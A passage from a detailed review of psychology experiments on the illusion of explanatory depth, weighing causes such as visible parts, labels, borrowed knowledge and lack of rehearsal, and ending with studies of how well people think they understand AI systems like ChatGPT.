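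The results of Wilson's second session are similarly ambiguous. When the returning students were about to explain devices that had not been in the first session, they rated their understanding only 2.91 on average. First ratings had averaged about 4.1 in Wilson's other experiment, where students were new to the task. Explaining the new devices lowered the average only to 2.82, a drop that could be due to chance. The students may have learned the week before that they understand household devices poorly. They may also have learned how much detail the experimenters wanted for a 5. Either would lower the first ratings and leave little room for a further drop.

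#### Locks may simply be harder than pasta

If people overrate themselves on whatever is difficult, the contrast between procedures and devices could come from the difficulty of the items that experimenters happened to choose. For example, more people can cook pasta than can explain a lock. Results also vary a lot between devices. In an earlier experiment that Wilson describes, with 51 participants and five devices, self-ratings dropped by 0.37 standard deviations for a can opener, 0.67 for a zipper and 0.83 for a car's ignition system, but showed no reliable drop for one device. An experimenter who chose only devices like that one might have concluded that mechanisms don't mislead people.

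Complexity seems to matter even when people explain nothing. A research digest from the British Psychological Society describes experiments in which people only reflected on how well they could explain an object, which corrected their confidence less when the object was simpler. Five seconds of reflection worked as well as twenty, so people were probably not composing explanations in their heads. The researchers thought people were quickly judging how complex the object was. According to Wilson, reflecting lowers ratings less than writing an explanation does, so noticing complexity probably does not explain all of the usual drop.

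Complexity may be part of the cause rather than an artefact, since several nested levels are one form of complexity. To test whether the kind of knowledge also matters, experimenters could compare a hard procedure, such as tying a bow tie, with an easy mechanism, such as a seesaw. If ratings fell for the bow tie but not for the seesaw, difficulty would explain the 2002 results better than the kind of knowledge does.

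#### Looking informed, then looking modest

People might also exaggerate their knowledge at first to seem informed and then, after giving an experimenter a poor explanation, lower their ratings to seem modest. When Rozenblit and Keil warned participants that a test would follow, the drop shrank but did not disappear, according to Skeptophilia, which quotes the paper on this point. People who are knowingly bluffing have good reason to stop when they expect to be caught, so bluffing probably can't explain the drop that remained. It may not explain all of the reduction either, because a warning could also make people check what they know before they answer. The small drop for capitals also counts against bluffing.

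In Wilson's first experiment, the size of the drop in ratings depended on the explanation, whereas modesty would presumably lower ratings by about the same amount whatever a person had written. When students judged an explanation 20 percentage points less complete, they lowered their rating by about 0.7 points more, and each missing causal link was associated with a further drop of about 0.08 points. The drop for unexplained devices did not depend on the quality of the explanations, so modesty could account for some of that drop.

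## Experiments on visible parts and on mistaking what a thing does for how it works

In Studies 11 and 12 of their 2002 paper, Rozenblit and Keil looked for properties of devices that predict how confident people are that they understand them and how far they overrate their understanding. These properties included the number of parts and the ratio of visible to hidden parts, which is high for a can opener and low for a television. People's first ratings had a strong positive correlation with that ratio. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion is most robust when people can see a mechanism and work out an explanation on the spot.

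In an invented example, a can opener with eight visible parts and two hidden ones has a visible-to-hidden ratio of 4, and a television with ten visible parts and 500 hidden ones has a ratio of 0.02. If people rate the can opener at 5 and the television at 2, the ratio predicts their ratings well, but so does the total number of parts (10 against 510), which is Zemla and Corral's objection. A correlation across different devices can't show which of the two matters.

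People in the 2002 studies rated devices from a list of names, so "visible" means visible in ordinary use. Visible parts can cause the illusion only if people remember much less than they think about parts they see all the time.

### Chains around both wheels

Bicycles are a good test of this because their important parts are all visible. Zemla and Corral cite experiments that Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, published in 2006. She gave people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to draw in the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame. She then asked them to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, to check whether poor drawing explained their mistakes. Lawson counted only errors that would badly impair a real bicycle. The most common error in the drawings was a misplaced chain, usually looped around both wheels, where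 it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

| Group | Number of people | Made an error when drawing | Made an error when choosing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about what each part does | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% |

The hint about function probably did no harm. The group that received it included more women, and among the non-experts, women made about three times as many errors as men, perhaps because they had less experience repairing bicycles. Zemla and Corral say the results show that most people, including many experts, got the parts wrong. That is a little too strong, since about half of the non-experts and only about one in ten experts made an error. Still, nearly all the participants who rarely or never cycled had once learned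 to ride.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to the visible-parts cause. Non-experts did about as well as experts when they had a bicycle to look at, so they understood the task and could find the information they needed by looking. Without a bicycle, many of them didn't remember that information. This supports half of the visible-parts cause, that people rely on seeing the object for information they don't remember. It doesn't show whether they mistake what they see for what they remember and rate themselves higher as a result.

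Lawson's participants also rated their knowledge of how bicycles work, from 1 to 7, before and after the task. The first two groups began at 4.6 and 4.2 and ended 0.1 and 0.2 lower, drops that could be due to chance. She gave them no feedback, so someone who drew the chain around both wheels may not have noticed the mistake. Still, participants who rated themselves higher at the start tended to make fewer errors, with correlations of −0.43 and −0.36.

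*Adults' Familiarity with Everyday Mechanical Objects*, Seamon's undergraduate project at the University of Hawaii, tested whether visibility raises confidence by varying how much people could see of the same object, a toy water gun. One version was clear and the other hid its insides. The illusion was greater for the clear gun. Seamon had predicted the opposite, so a wish to confirm the prediction can't explain the result, but one toy in one student project is weak evidence. The illusion was smaller in a follow-up where people chose the object they felt surest they understood, again contrary to prediction. Perhaps people have some idea of which objects they know best, even when they overrate how well they know them.

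### The same device, whole and in pieces

Zemla and Corral used many more devices, and their result points in the opposite direction. In their Experiment 1, 329 undergraduates answered the question "How well do you understand how a ___ works?" about 41 devices, on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely well". About half saw a picture of each whole device, and the others saw a picture showing its parts, such as a car with its bonnet open or a ballpoint pen taken apart.

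Students who saw whole devices gave an average rating of 5.37, compared with 4.22 for those who saw the parts. Changing the picture thus made a difference of 1.15 points, which is larger than the average drop of 0.72 in Wilson and Marsh's experiment, where students had to write explanations. However, the two experiments used different students and devices. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for 40 of the 41 devices, and almost the same in both groups for the other, a spray bottle.

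Zemla and Corral attribute the gap to functional substitution, arguing that seeing the parts made students think about mechanisms, but they acknowledge other explanations. Students may have noticed parts they did not recognise and sensibly concluded that they understood the device less well than they had thought. The pictures may also have made students wonder what each part was for without making them think about the mechanism. The pictures also varied in quality because they came from internet searches. Some showed the parts in neat rows, while others showed a jumble or the inside of a machine that was still assembled.

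Another possibility is that people focus on the visible parts of a device and neglect the hidden ones, which is how Meyers and colleagues describe the visible-parts cause. This differs from mistaking what one can see for what one remembers, and it predicts the result of Experiment 1, because people can't neglect normally hidden parts that are in front of them. It fits the 2002 correlation less well. If people ignored what they couldn't see, a television should seem about as easy to understand as a can opener, yet people gave higher ratings to devices with mostly visible parts.

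Zemla and Corral did not test what the students knew, so it is unclear whether 5.37 was too high or 4.22 too low. Unlike Rozenblit and Keil, they also did not use a model explanation to train students on the scale. A student who looked at a whole stapler and rated how well she could use one may have been right. The experiment therefore shows that a picture can change which knowledge people rate, or how much of it they think they have, but not that the higher rating was an illusion.

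#### Questions about scars and alarm clocks

In Experiment 2, Zemla and Corral removed the pictures so that students could learn nothing about the devices from the materials. Another 381 undergraduates rated the same 41 devices. Some also judged whether an unrelated statement presented with each device was true or false, while a control group only rated the devices. One group judged statements about functions, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. Another judged statements about mechanisms, such as that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Students never learned whether their answers were right.

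| What students saw | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Picture of the whole device (Experiment 1) | 5.37 |
| No picture and no statements (Experiment 2) | 5.11 |
| No picture, statements about functions (Experiment 2) | 5.10 |
| No picture, statements about mechanisms (Experiment 2) | 4.84 |
| Picture of the exposed parts (Experiment 1) | 4.22 |

Thinking about unrelated mechanisms lowered ratings by about a quarter of a point, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 for the pictures. The differences are statistically significant, but not by much (*p* = .03 against the function group and .023 against the control group). Zemla and Corral also report that average ratings were lower in the mechanism group than in the function group for 36 of the 41 devices. That count is weaker evidence than it seems because the same students rated every device. If the mechanism group happened to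 include more students who give low ratings to everything, its average would be lower for nearly every device.

The function group and the control group gave almost identical ratings. Zemla and Corral suggest that people may judge their understanding of devices by function unless prompted otherwise, though they warn against concluding much from the lack of a difference. They also cite Joo, Yousif and Keil, who asked people what someone posing a "why" question about an object "really wanted to know". People preferred versions of the question about function for man-made objects but not for non-living natural things. So it seems plausible that people read questions about devices as questions about function by default, at least when the questions ask "why".

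The main alternative explanation is that the statements about mechanisms were harder. Students who had just struggled with statements about scars and serotonin might feel less knowledgeable about everything. To check this, Zemla and Corral compared the two experiments device by device. Devices whose ratings fell more when students saw the parts also tended to show larger drops after statements about mechanisms (*r* = .32). A general loss of confidence would not obviously produce this pattern, but the correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between devices.

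Meyers and colleagues found that people report knowing less about snow after failing to explain a zipper, which gives the rival explanation some support. Snow has no function, so people can't have lowered that rating by switching from what snow is for to how it forms. A loss of confidence explains the drop more easily. Zemla and Corral propose giving people hard maths problems before they rate devices. If the problems lowered ratings as much as the statements about mechanisms did, there would be little reason to think that mechanisms mattered in Experiment 2. Zemla and Corral note that both explanations could be partly right.

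Their theory also predicts that if people understand a device's mechanism better than its function, thinking about mechanisms should *raise* their ratings. Such devices are rare. Zemla and Corral's example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device of gears. Imaging has revealed more and more of its parts, but its exact purpose is uncertain. Ordinary participants would first have to learn how its gears connect, but an experimenter could invent a simpler device to test the prediction.

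Differences between students are less informative. In Experiment 1, students with better working memory gave somewhat lower ratings, as did those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, which uses puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In Experiment 2, neither relation appeared, and students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking gave higher ratings, which Zemla and Corral had not expected.

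### Asking about parts, and asking about tides

The wording of a question can have some of the same effect as pictures. In one experiment, Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla asked some people how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, and others how well they understood how its *parts* enable it to work. According to Zemla and Corral, people gave lower first ratings when the question mentioned parts, and their ratings fell less after they tried to explain. This agrees with Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's finding that the drop is smaller when people rate their understanding of the physical workings from the start.

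The word "parts" may make people think about the mechanism instead of about writing, which would favour functional substitution. It may also remind them that a pen has an inside, which would favour neglect of hidden parts. We can't tell which explanation is right from this result or from the pictures.

To test abstract thinking, Alter and colleagues had some people first explain *why* they do things such as driving a car or backing up a computer, and had others explain *how* they do them. This did not change first ratings, but the people who gave the more concrete *how* explanations then showed a smaller illusion.

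Invented numbers show why the unchanged first ratings are a problem for the theory. Suppose both groups first rate their understanding at 4.5, and after explaining, the abstract group rates it at 3.3 and the concrete group at 3.9. The drops are 1.2 and 0.6, so the concrete group has the smaller illusion by the usual measure. But the groups differ only in their second ratings. Perhaps people in a concrete frame of mind wrote better explanations or judged them more leniently, but neither would explain why people start out at 4.5.

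Zemla and Corral offer two reasons why the first ratings might not have changed even if the theory is correct. One is that describing how you drive a car means listing steps and doesn't involve the engine. The other is that participants had seen a detailed model explanation, which may already have made the question clear.

Mistaking what a thing does for how it works can't explain overconfidence about tides and earthquakes, which have no function, but it could add to overconfidence about devices. Rozenblit and Keil found a larger illusion for devices, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* < .07, when the usual threshold is .05). They took the difference as a sign that confusing function with mechanism plays a small part.

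Even a firmer difference would have been hard to interpret, because tides and toilets differ in more than function. You can lift the lid of a toilet tank and watch the float, but you can't watch the Moon's gravity pull on the sea. If visible parts cause overconfidence, that would also make people less overconfident about tides than about toilets.

### Pictures that make people feel they understand more

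Several experiments have found that pictures can raise people's ratings of their own understanding or ability, even if looking at the insides of a pen lowers them. Zemla and Corral cite work by Ikeda and colleagues, in which people read about neuroscience findings accompanied by either images of brain activation or a bar graph with the same information. People who saw the brain images rated their understanding higher. The uninformative video of a pilot landing a plane likewise raised viewers' confidence that they could land one.

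Cardwell, Lindsay and colleagues (2017), in *Uninformative Photos Can Increase People's Perceived Knowledge of Complicated Processes*, came closest to the question that Zemla and Corral asked. In six experiments, people rated how well they understood processes such as how rainbows form. Some processes appeared with a related photo and others appeared alone. People tended to say that they understood the processes with photos better. A photo of a rainbow doesn't show how light bends inside raindrops, so it can hardly have improved anyone's understanding.

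Such a photo might help by making the subject easier to call to mind, and people might mistake that ease for understanding. Or they might treat the photo as a small piece of evidence. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) tested these two explanations for belief, using comparisons such as the claim that pears contain more fibre than plums. People think about pears first, so a photo of pears should make the claim easier to process, and a photo of plums should make it harder. If people treat photos as evidence, either photo should work equally well. In two experiments with 1,200 people in total, photos of the first thing made people more likely to accept the claims, and photos of the second made them less likely to. This favours ease of processing, though accepting a claim about pears is quite different from feeling that one understands a mechanism.

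Interesting details can also reduce how much people learn. Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which people heard a lecture on how lightning forms. Those who heard a version with interesting asides, such as how many Americans lightning kills each year, later recalled less about how it forms. If pictures work the same way, they could raise perceived understanding while lowering tested understanding, but the brain-image and photo results concern only people's ratings.

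### What might decide the direction

Part of the conflict may come from what each experiment compared. Cardwell and colleagues compared a photo with no photo, whereas Zemla and Corral compared a photo of the whole device with a photo of its parts. In Zemla and Corral's second experiment, a control group rated the same devices with no picture and gave an average of 5.11. Compared with that average, a picture of the whole device raised ratings by 0.26, and a picture of the parts lowered them by 0.89. The comparison is rough, because different students took part in the two experiments. But it suggests that an ordinary photo raises ratings slightly, much as a photo of a rainbow does, and that exposed parts have a separate effect that outweighs this increase.

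The clear water gun still doesn't fit, because its exposed parts went with a larger illusion. The effect may depend on whether people recognise what the parts do. Someone looking into a clear water gun can probably follow the trigger to the pump and the pump to the nozzle, so they seem to see how it works. Under a car's bonnet, the same person would notice a dozen parts whose names and functions they don't know. A brain image would belong with the gun, since a bright patch can seem to show where the explanation is, even to someone who doesn't know what the patch means.

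| What the picture shows | Example | Predicted effect on ratings, compared with no picture | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing from outside | A rainbow, a whole stapler | Small rise | Cardwell and colleagues; the rough comparison between Zemla and Corral's two experiments |
| Parts whose jobs the viewer thinks are obvious | A clear water gun, a bicycle | Rise | Only Seamon, who reports the size of the illusion |
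| Parts the viewer can't assign a job to | A car engine | Fall | Zemla and Corral's Experiment 1, which did not measure whether students recognised the parts |

This is only a hypothesis, and none of these experiments varied how well people recognised the parts. Experiments described in the British Psychological Society's digest rule out a simpler version, in which familiar pictures raise confidence and unfamiliar ones lower it. Students judged whether statements were true, such as that a certain celebrity was alive. A photo of the celebrity made them more likely to say the statement was true, and the effect was stronger when they didn't know the person. A stranger's face gives people something to attach a name to, but it doesn't show them a part they ought to be able to explain.

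Zemla and Corral have published their pictures and raw data, which provide much of the material for a first test. The effect of exposing the parts varied considerably between devices. A new group of people could look at each picture and say which parts they could assign a function to. If the hypothesis is right, ratings should have fallen most for the devices whose parts the new group recognised least. The absence of such a relation across the 41 devices would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

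A proper experiment would show the same device with its parts either connected or scattered, and would teach some people beforehand what each part does. It would also remove the picture before people explained the device. Lawson's non-experts did well with a bicycle in front of them, so people who rate their understanding of a transparent water gun highly may be right as long as they can see it.

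## Experiments on labels, borrowed knowledge and rarely rehearsed explanations

Experiments on names and on other people's knowledge test causes of the illusion that can operate when the object is out of view. Someone who puts the water gun away can no longer trace the path from trigger to nozzle, but they still know the words "trigger" and "nozzle" and can still look up how the gun works. But many of these experiments ask people to rate an explanation instead of their own understanding, and a reader can like an explanation without believing that they could give it.

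### Words, brains and jargon

In *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings* (2014), Jonathan Kominsky and Keil asked children and adults to predict how many differences they could list between the meanings of two words, and then to list them. Someone who predicts six differences between a stoat and a weasel, but can write only that stoats are bigger and have a black tip on the tail, has overestimated their knowledge by four differences. Children and adults consistently expected to list more differences than they could, and the effect was stronger in young children.

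This task measures people's own knowledge by testing what they can list. Counting differences is also less affected by changes in how people interpret a rating scale, and it doesn't depend on their noticing that they have failed. Kindergarten children did not clearly lower their ratings for devices, but if young children overestimate how many differences they can list, they may also have overrated their understanding of devices without noticing. However, knowing how two words differ is not the same as knowing how a mechanism works.

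In another of the studies, adults judged themselves accurately on a different language task, so general overconfidence doesn't explain the result. Label confusion might explain it. Omar knows both words and may mistake that for knowing how the animals differ. Kominsky and Keil favour another explanation, that people underestimate how much they rely on knowledge borrowed from outside sources to fix what a word refers to. Omar can talk about stoats because a zoologist could settle any dispute about which animals are stoats.

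In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues wrote good explanations and circular ones for psychological findings. To some, they added a remark about the brain that explained nothing further. Neuroscientists didn't find the explanations more satisfying with the remarks, but other people did, especially when the explanations were circular. Participants didn't rate their own understanding, so the experiment can't show that the remarks caused an illusion of explanatory depth.

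It is also doubtful that the effect comes from labels. In a later paper by Weisberg and two other colleagues, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, the 322 people in the first study also found longer explanations more satisfying, so some of the appeal could come from length. The group also found that technical terms such as "fMRI imaging" added no appeal beyond that of a plain mention of brain scans. Perhaps people like neuroscience explanations because they seem to reach a deeper level, which would be closer to level confusion than to an effect of labels.

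#### Explanations that are only a name

Hemmatian and Sloman (2018) tested labels more directly, using explanations that offer little more than a label. In an example from Hemmatian (2020), a psychiatrist meets a patient with a combination of symptoms she has never seen before. She asks two colleagues why the patient has them, and they answer, "Because she has favoniphobia." The label gives no information about what causes the symptoms, but people rated answers like this more highly if they had learned that the label was in common use. They did so even when they had also learned that the symptoms occurred together by accident, and the label still led them to believe in a common cause.

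*What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* reports that even mental health professionals show the same preference. In *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, Molnar and Sloman found across four experiments that American partisans considered a circular explanation more informative when they thought a political community had adopted its label.

All of these experiments measure how good an explanation seems, but Sofia might think the answer is good and still know that she couldn't explain the symptoms to anyone else. The experiments also vary how many other people use a label, so they don't separate the effect of the name itself from the effect of believing that someone understands what it stands for.

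#### Jargon and the reader's own ability to explain

In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Cruz and Lombrozo measured how appealing readers found an explanation and how confident they were in their own explanations. One of the circular texts explains why some sweets give off sparks when crushed: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A second version adds that charged leptons collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves.

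Adding such terms raised readers' satisfaction by 0.68 points. When the terms replaced plain words, readers found the text less comprehensible but still 0.40 points more satisfying than the plain version. In complete explanations, adding jargon made no detectable difference to satisfaction, and replacing plain words with jargon lowered it. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it.

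Even made-up terms such as "dryholysis", which stood in for "hydrolysis", made circular explanations more satisfying. Unfamiliar terms are hard to process, so labels seem to have an effect that fluency can't explain. This result may still be consistent with Hemmatian and Sloman's finding that people think less of labels that few others use, because readers had no particular reason to suspect that "dryholysis" was invented and may have assumed that scientists use it.

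In one study, 512 people read circular explanations with and without jargon and predicted how highly another person would rate their own explanations. They then wrote their explanations and predicted again. Before writing, they expected ratings about 0.8 points higher on topics they had read about in jargon. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.2. Predictions fell by 0.42 points where the text had contained jargon and rose by 0.17 where it had not, and merely asking people twice is unlikely to have moved them in opposite directions.

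Another 421 people rated a set of these explanations. The table compares explanations people wrote after reading jargon with those written after reading plain text.

| What the writer did with the jargon | Share of explanations | Writer's prediction beforehand | Writer's prediction afterwards | Rating by other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left it out | 78% | 0.79 higher | 0.16 higher | 0.14 higher, which could be chance |
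| Kept at least some | 22% | 1.10 higher | 0.62 higher | 0.92 higher |

Reading jargon usually made people expect to write a better explanation than they did. This is the best evidence here that labels can make people think they understand more without improving what they can do.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Cruz and Lombrozo predicted that readers of jargon would overestimate how well others would rate their explanations, but participants in every group underestimated their ratings. Jargon gave readers unjustified confidence only relative to readers of plain text. The raters were also laypeople, who tend to like jargon, so an explanation that kept the word "leptons" may have scored well even if its writer didn't know what a lepton is.

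### Knowledge held by scientists and search engines

In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about newly discovered natural phenomena, such as a glowing rock, without explaining how they worked. People who read that scientists understood the phenomenon rated their *own* understanding higher than people who read that scientists did not yet understand it.

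Neither group had learned anything about the mechanism, so the difference can't reflect better knowledge of it. But the difference was small, and even the people who had read that scientists understood the rock claimed little understanding of it themselves. Their average rating was only 1.90, near the bottom of the scale, according to a news item from the Association for Psychological Science, *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too*.

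In the second of the four experiments, ratings did not rise when people read that scientists had an explanation but were keeping it secret. This makes it unlikely that people took the scientists' success as a sign that the rock must be fairly easy to understand, since a secret explanation would be as good a sign of that as a published one. The ratings depended on whether people thought they could get at the explanation. A third experiment again ruled out the possibility that the rock just seemed easier to understand, and also that people were giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

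This comes closer to isolating its cause than any of the experiments on labels. It also seems to hold up elsewhere. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan found the predicted effect in China (*Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*). Gaviria and Corredor cite further work by Rabb and colleagues in which people were more likely to overestimate their knowledge of a topic when they thought others in their community understood it.

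Sloman and Rabb say people live in a "community of knowledge". Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) summarises this as people blending the expertise they see in others into their assessment of their own understanding. But this can't fully explain Omar's rating of 5 for the flush toilet. The capital of Peru is at least as easy to look up as how a toilet works, and other people certainly know it, yet people overrate their knowledge of capitals much less. Borrowed knowledge may inflate ratings only when people can't quickly check what they know themselves.

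#### Why searching makes people more confident

Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil (2015) studied internet search in nine experiments, published as *Searching for Explanations*. In the basic design, some people looked up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, while others did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as the weather. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

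Searchers may have taken the question to mean how well they could answer with a search engine at hand. To check, the researchers asked people to choose a picture showing how active their brain would be while they answered. Searchers chose pictures with more activity, which suggests that they thought the knowledge was in their heads.

It is less clear whether this shows that people count the internet's knowledge as their own. Sloman and Rabb varied whether people had access to an explanation, whereas Fisher and colleagues varied whether people had just been searching. Those who had not been searching could presumably still have gone online later as easily as anyone else. Searching may remind people of how much they can look up, or finding answers may make them feel generally capable.

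In *Understanding Why Searching the Internet Inflates Confidence in Explanatory Ability* (2023), Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching. The searchers rated their ability to explain things higher, so the information itself did not cause the difference. The pictures on the web pages did not cause it either, although in other experiments photos can raise perceived understanding.

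The remaining explanation is something about the search itself. People who choose their own search terms and pick a page may feel that they came up with the answer, which is a mistake about who did the work rather than where the knowledge is. An experiment could separate these two mistakes by letting everyone search, then telling half of them, before they rate themselves, that they will have no internet access for the next week. That half's ratings should fall if people count knowledge they can reach as their own, but should change little if people feel that they came up with the answer.

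### What trying to explain reveals

Researchers can quickly change what people are told about a glowing rock, but they can't easily give someone years of practice at explaining how a toilet works. Most of the evidence on lack of rehearsal therefore comes from watching people attempt an explanation they have probably never given before.

In the 2013 experiments on political extremism, Philip Fernbach, Sloman and colleagues asked some people to explain step by step how a policy, such as a national flat tax, would work, and asked others to list their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Only the people who explained how a policy would work lowered their ratings of how well they understood it. Both groups wrote about the same policies and rated themselves twice, so neither the writing nor the second rating can account for the difference.

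The experiments also found that explaining a policy made people's opinions more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) reported that three preregistered close replications failed to reproduce this effect. Those failures don't show that explaining a policy also fails to lower people's ratings of their understanding. Meyers and colleagues list both the original study and Crawford and Ruscio's as ones in which control tasks usually produced no drop in those ratings, and Gaviria and Corredor cite Sloman and Vives (2022) as further evidence that people overrate their understanding of policies.

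Lack of rehearsal would explain why only the people who explained a policy lowered their ratings, but so would the fact that it is almost impossible to fail at giving a reason. "I think it's fairer" is a complete answer, whereas a causal account of a flat tax has gaps that even its writer can see. People might lower their ratings whenever they visibly fail, regardless of how often they have tried before. One could test this by comparing people who have explained flat taxes many times, such as economics teachers, with people who know as much but never have to explain them.

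#### Explaining a helicopter, doubting a zipper

If people have few past failures to judge by, then failing to explain one thing should make them less confident that they understand other things they have never explained. Meyers and colleagues found this effect in three experiments. In the first, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and then re-rated all six. Ratings fell for both the device they had explained and the ones they had not. The drop was not detectably different between dissimilar devices, such as a zipper and a helicopter, and similar ones, such as a speedometer and a quartz watch.

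The second experiment, with 327 people, added a control group that typed out a paragraph from an image instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, by about half as much as those of the people who explained something. The paragraph only described a room in a house (Wilson mistakenly calls it an explanation), so copying it can't have shown anyone how much there is to know about zippers. More likely, being asked again made people think a little harder about the devices. The drop was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, but Meyers and colleagues point out that it might largely account for some published effects, such as the effect of merely reflecting on one's ability to explain.

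The third experiment mixed devices with snow, earthquakes and two economic policies, and explaining one kind of subject also lowered people's confidence that they understood other kinds. Oddly, people who explained how a speedometer works said afterwards that they understood speedometers slightly better, but lowered their ratings for everything else. The same happened with people who explained how snow forms.

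That doesn't fit a simple account in which people fail at one thing and conclude that they would fail at others, because these people did not seem to think they had failed. Perhaps writing any explanation shows people how much a full one requires, and they then apply that stricter standard to whatever they have not just written about. That would point to the unclear end point as a cause, not lack of rehearsal. Also, 119 people explained and 145 copied in this experiment, which suggests that more people dropped out when they had to explain. If those who dropped out were the least inclined to question themselves, the drop among those who stayed would look too large. However, Meyers and colleagues note that the effects were smaller in this experiment than in the second, where fewer people seem to have dropped out.

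An unpublished manuscript by Scott Roeder and Leif Nelson reports that explaining how to boil an egg, which people can do, lowered their ratings of how well they understood other things about as much as explaining a harder subject did. If so, ratings may fall even when people don't fail to explain something. But Roeder and Nelson had no group that explained nothing, so some of the drop could come from asking for ratings twice. By contrast, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (Meyers, 2024) found that people showed no illusion when the list of items included common procedures.

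Meyers proposes that explaining something reveals gaps in people's knowledge of it and also makes them feel temporarily less knowledgeable about most other things. The evidence comes partly from using ChatGPT to score people's explanations. The drop in people's ratings was related to how far their first rating exceeded the quality of their explanation, but only for the item they had explained. So after someone explains a zipper, a drop in their rating for the zipper seems to give some information about what they know, while a drop in their rating for snow seems to be mostly a change of mood.

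#### Why the drop does not identify the cause

If lack of rehearsal causes the illusion, Omar's rating should fall when he tries to explain a toilet for the first time, because the attempt will go badly and he will correct himself. But nearly every other cause predicts the same fall. Omar may have chosen 5 because he remembered seeing the open tank, because he knew the word "siphon", or because he could phone a plumber. In each case, he will still get stuck at the bend in the pipe and lower his rating. The fall therefore doesn't show that lack of rehearsal made his first rating too high.

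The lack-of-rehearsal account says that Omar had rarely explained such things before the experiment. To test it, researchers need to compare people who had different amounts of practice at explaining before their first rating, and check whether the more practised people rate themselves more accurately. Lower first ratings wouldn't be enough, because practice could make people underrate their understanding. A week after explaining some devices, Wilson's students gave low first ratings of their understanding of new ones, but those ratings could have been too low.

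Practice may also help less than one would hope. Wilson reports that when the returning students explained devices again, they could still lower their ratings a second time, so they had evidently not learned the full limits of their understanding from one round of failed explanations.

### Rating one's knowledge while remembering a pattern

Gaviria and Corredor's 2024 experiment varied memory load and time limits during the first rating, rather than what people did after it. The 255 Colombian students rated how well they understood eight events in their country's recent history, such as the creation of the FARC guerrilla group. Before each rating, students in the high-load group had two seconds to memorise two nonsense syllables and four coloured boxes in a three-by-three grid. They then had four seconds to choose a rating. The low-load group memorised three boxes in a straight line and could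 take as long as they liked. Each student later explained one event and re-rated their understanding of it.

Gaviria and Corredor expected that students with less spare attention would rely more on quick impressions, particularly how embarrassing it would be not to know about an event. Ratings fell by 0.99 points on average, so the students showed the illusion. But neither memory load nor the social value of the knowledge had a statistically significant effect on the size of the drop. It was 0.35 points larger under high memory load, which could be due to chance (*p* = .06).

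The memory scores gave a clearer result. Students who remembered the patterns less well showed larger drops, with correlations of −0.26 in the high-load group and −0.23 in the low-load group. In an unplanned follow-up analysis, Gaviria and Corredor fitted a model in which the load worsens memory performance, and poorer memory performance is associated with a larger illusion. The correlation in the low-load group raises a problem for this model. Those students got 97% of their easy task right, and the few who made mistakes may just have been paying less attention to everything, including how they rated themselves.

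Even a clear effect of memory load would not have shown which cause was at work, because load makes it harder to check a first impression whether it comes from a familiar name, a phone in one's pocket or never having had to explain the event. It would have shown that people could do better if they thought longer, but not what misleads them when they don't. The null result for social value is slight evidence against the wish to appear informed as a cause, although students valued knowing about the "high value" events only slightly more than the others (4.76 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale).

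The same experiment offers tentative evidence that rehearsal reduces the illusion. Ratings dropped about half a point less among students who had taken or were taking university courses on Colombian history than among the rest. Gaviria and Corredor had expected this because such students would have read and written more explanations of historical events. But students choose their courses, and those who chose history may have known more to begin with, which would make their high first ratings more accurate regardless of practice. Graduates also overrate their ability to explain their own subject, which would be compatible with this result if the benefit of practice fades. A cheap way to test this would be to survey graduates about how long ago they last had to explain the laws of thermodynamics.

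## Studies of AI systems that show no explanation

People can overrate their understanding of an AI system that has never explained anything to them. They may know the term "neural network", assume that some engineer understands the system, or use a chatbot every day without having to explain how it works. Researchers can attribute only the overestimation beyond this baseline to an explanation display.

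In a hypothetical study, two groups rate how well they understand a bank's risk model on a scale of 1 to 7. One group has seen only the model's scores, and the other has also seen feature bars. Everyone then predicts the scores of new applicants, and the researchers convert the results to the same scale.

| What people saw | Perceived understanding | Tested understanding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
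| Scores only | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Scores and feature bars | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Researchers who tested only the second group would attribute the whole 1.5-point gap to the bars, although 1.0 point of it exists without them. The bars raised ratings by one point, but half of that rise was justified because people's predictions also improved.

Researchers have to measure the starting gap with similar people judging the same system, so they can't subtract one study's figure from another's. Still, studies of AI systems that show no explanation give a rough idea of whether the starting gap is large.

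### Students explain ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) asked 170 high school and university students, none of them studying computer science, to rate how well they understood how ChatGPT works. This was in spring 2023, about five months after its release. After the usual training on the scale, the students rated their understanding at 4.17 out of 7 on average. Wilson and Marsh's undergraduates rated their understanding of household devices almost the same, at 4.12, though most people have lived with such devices all their lives.

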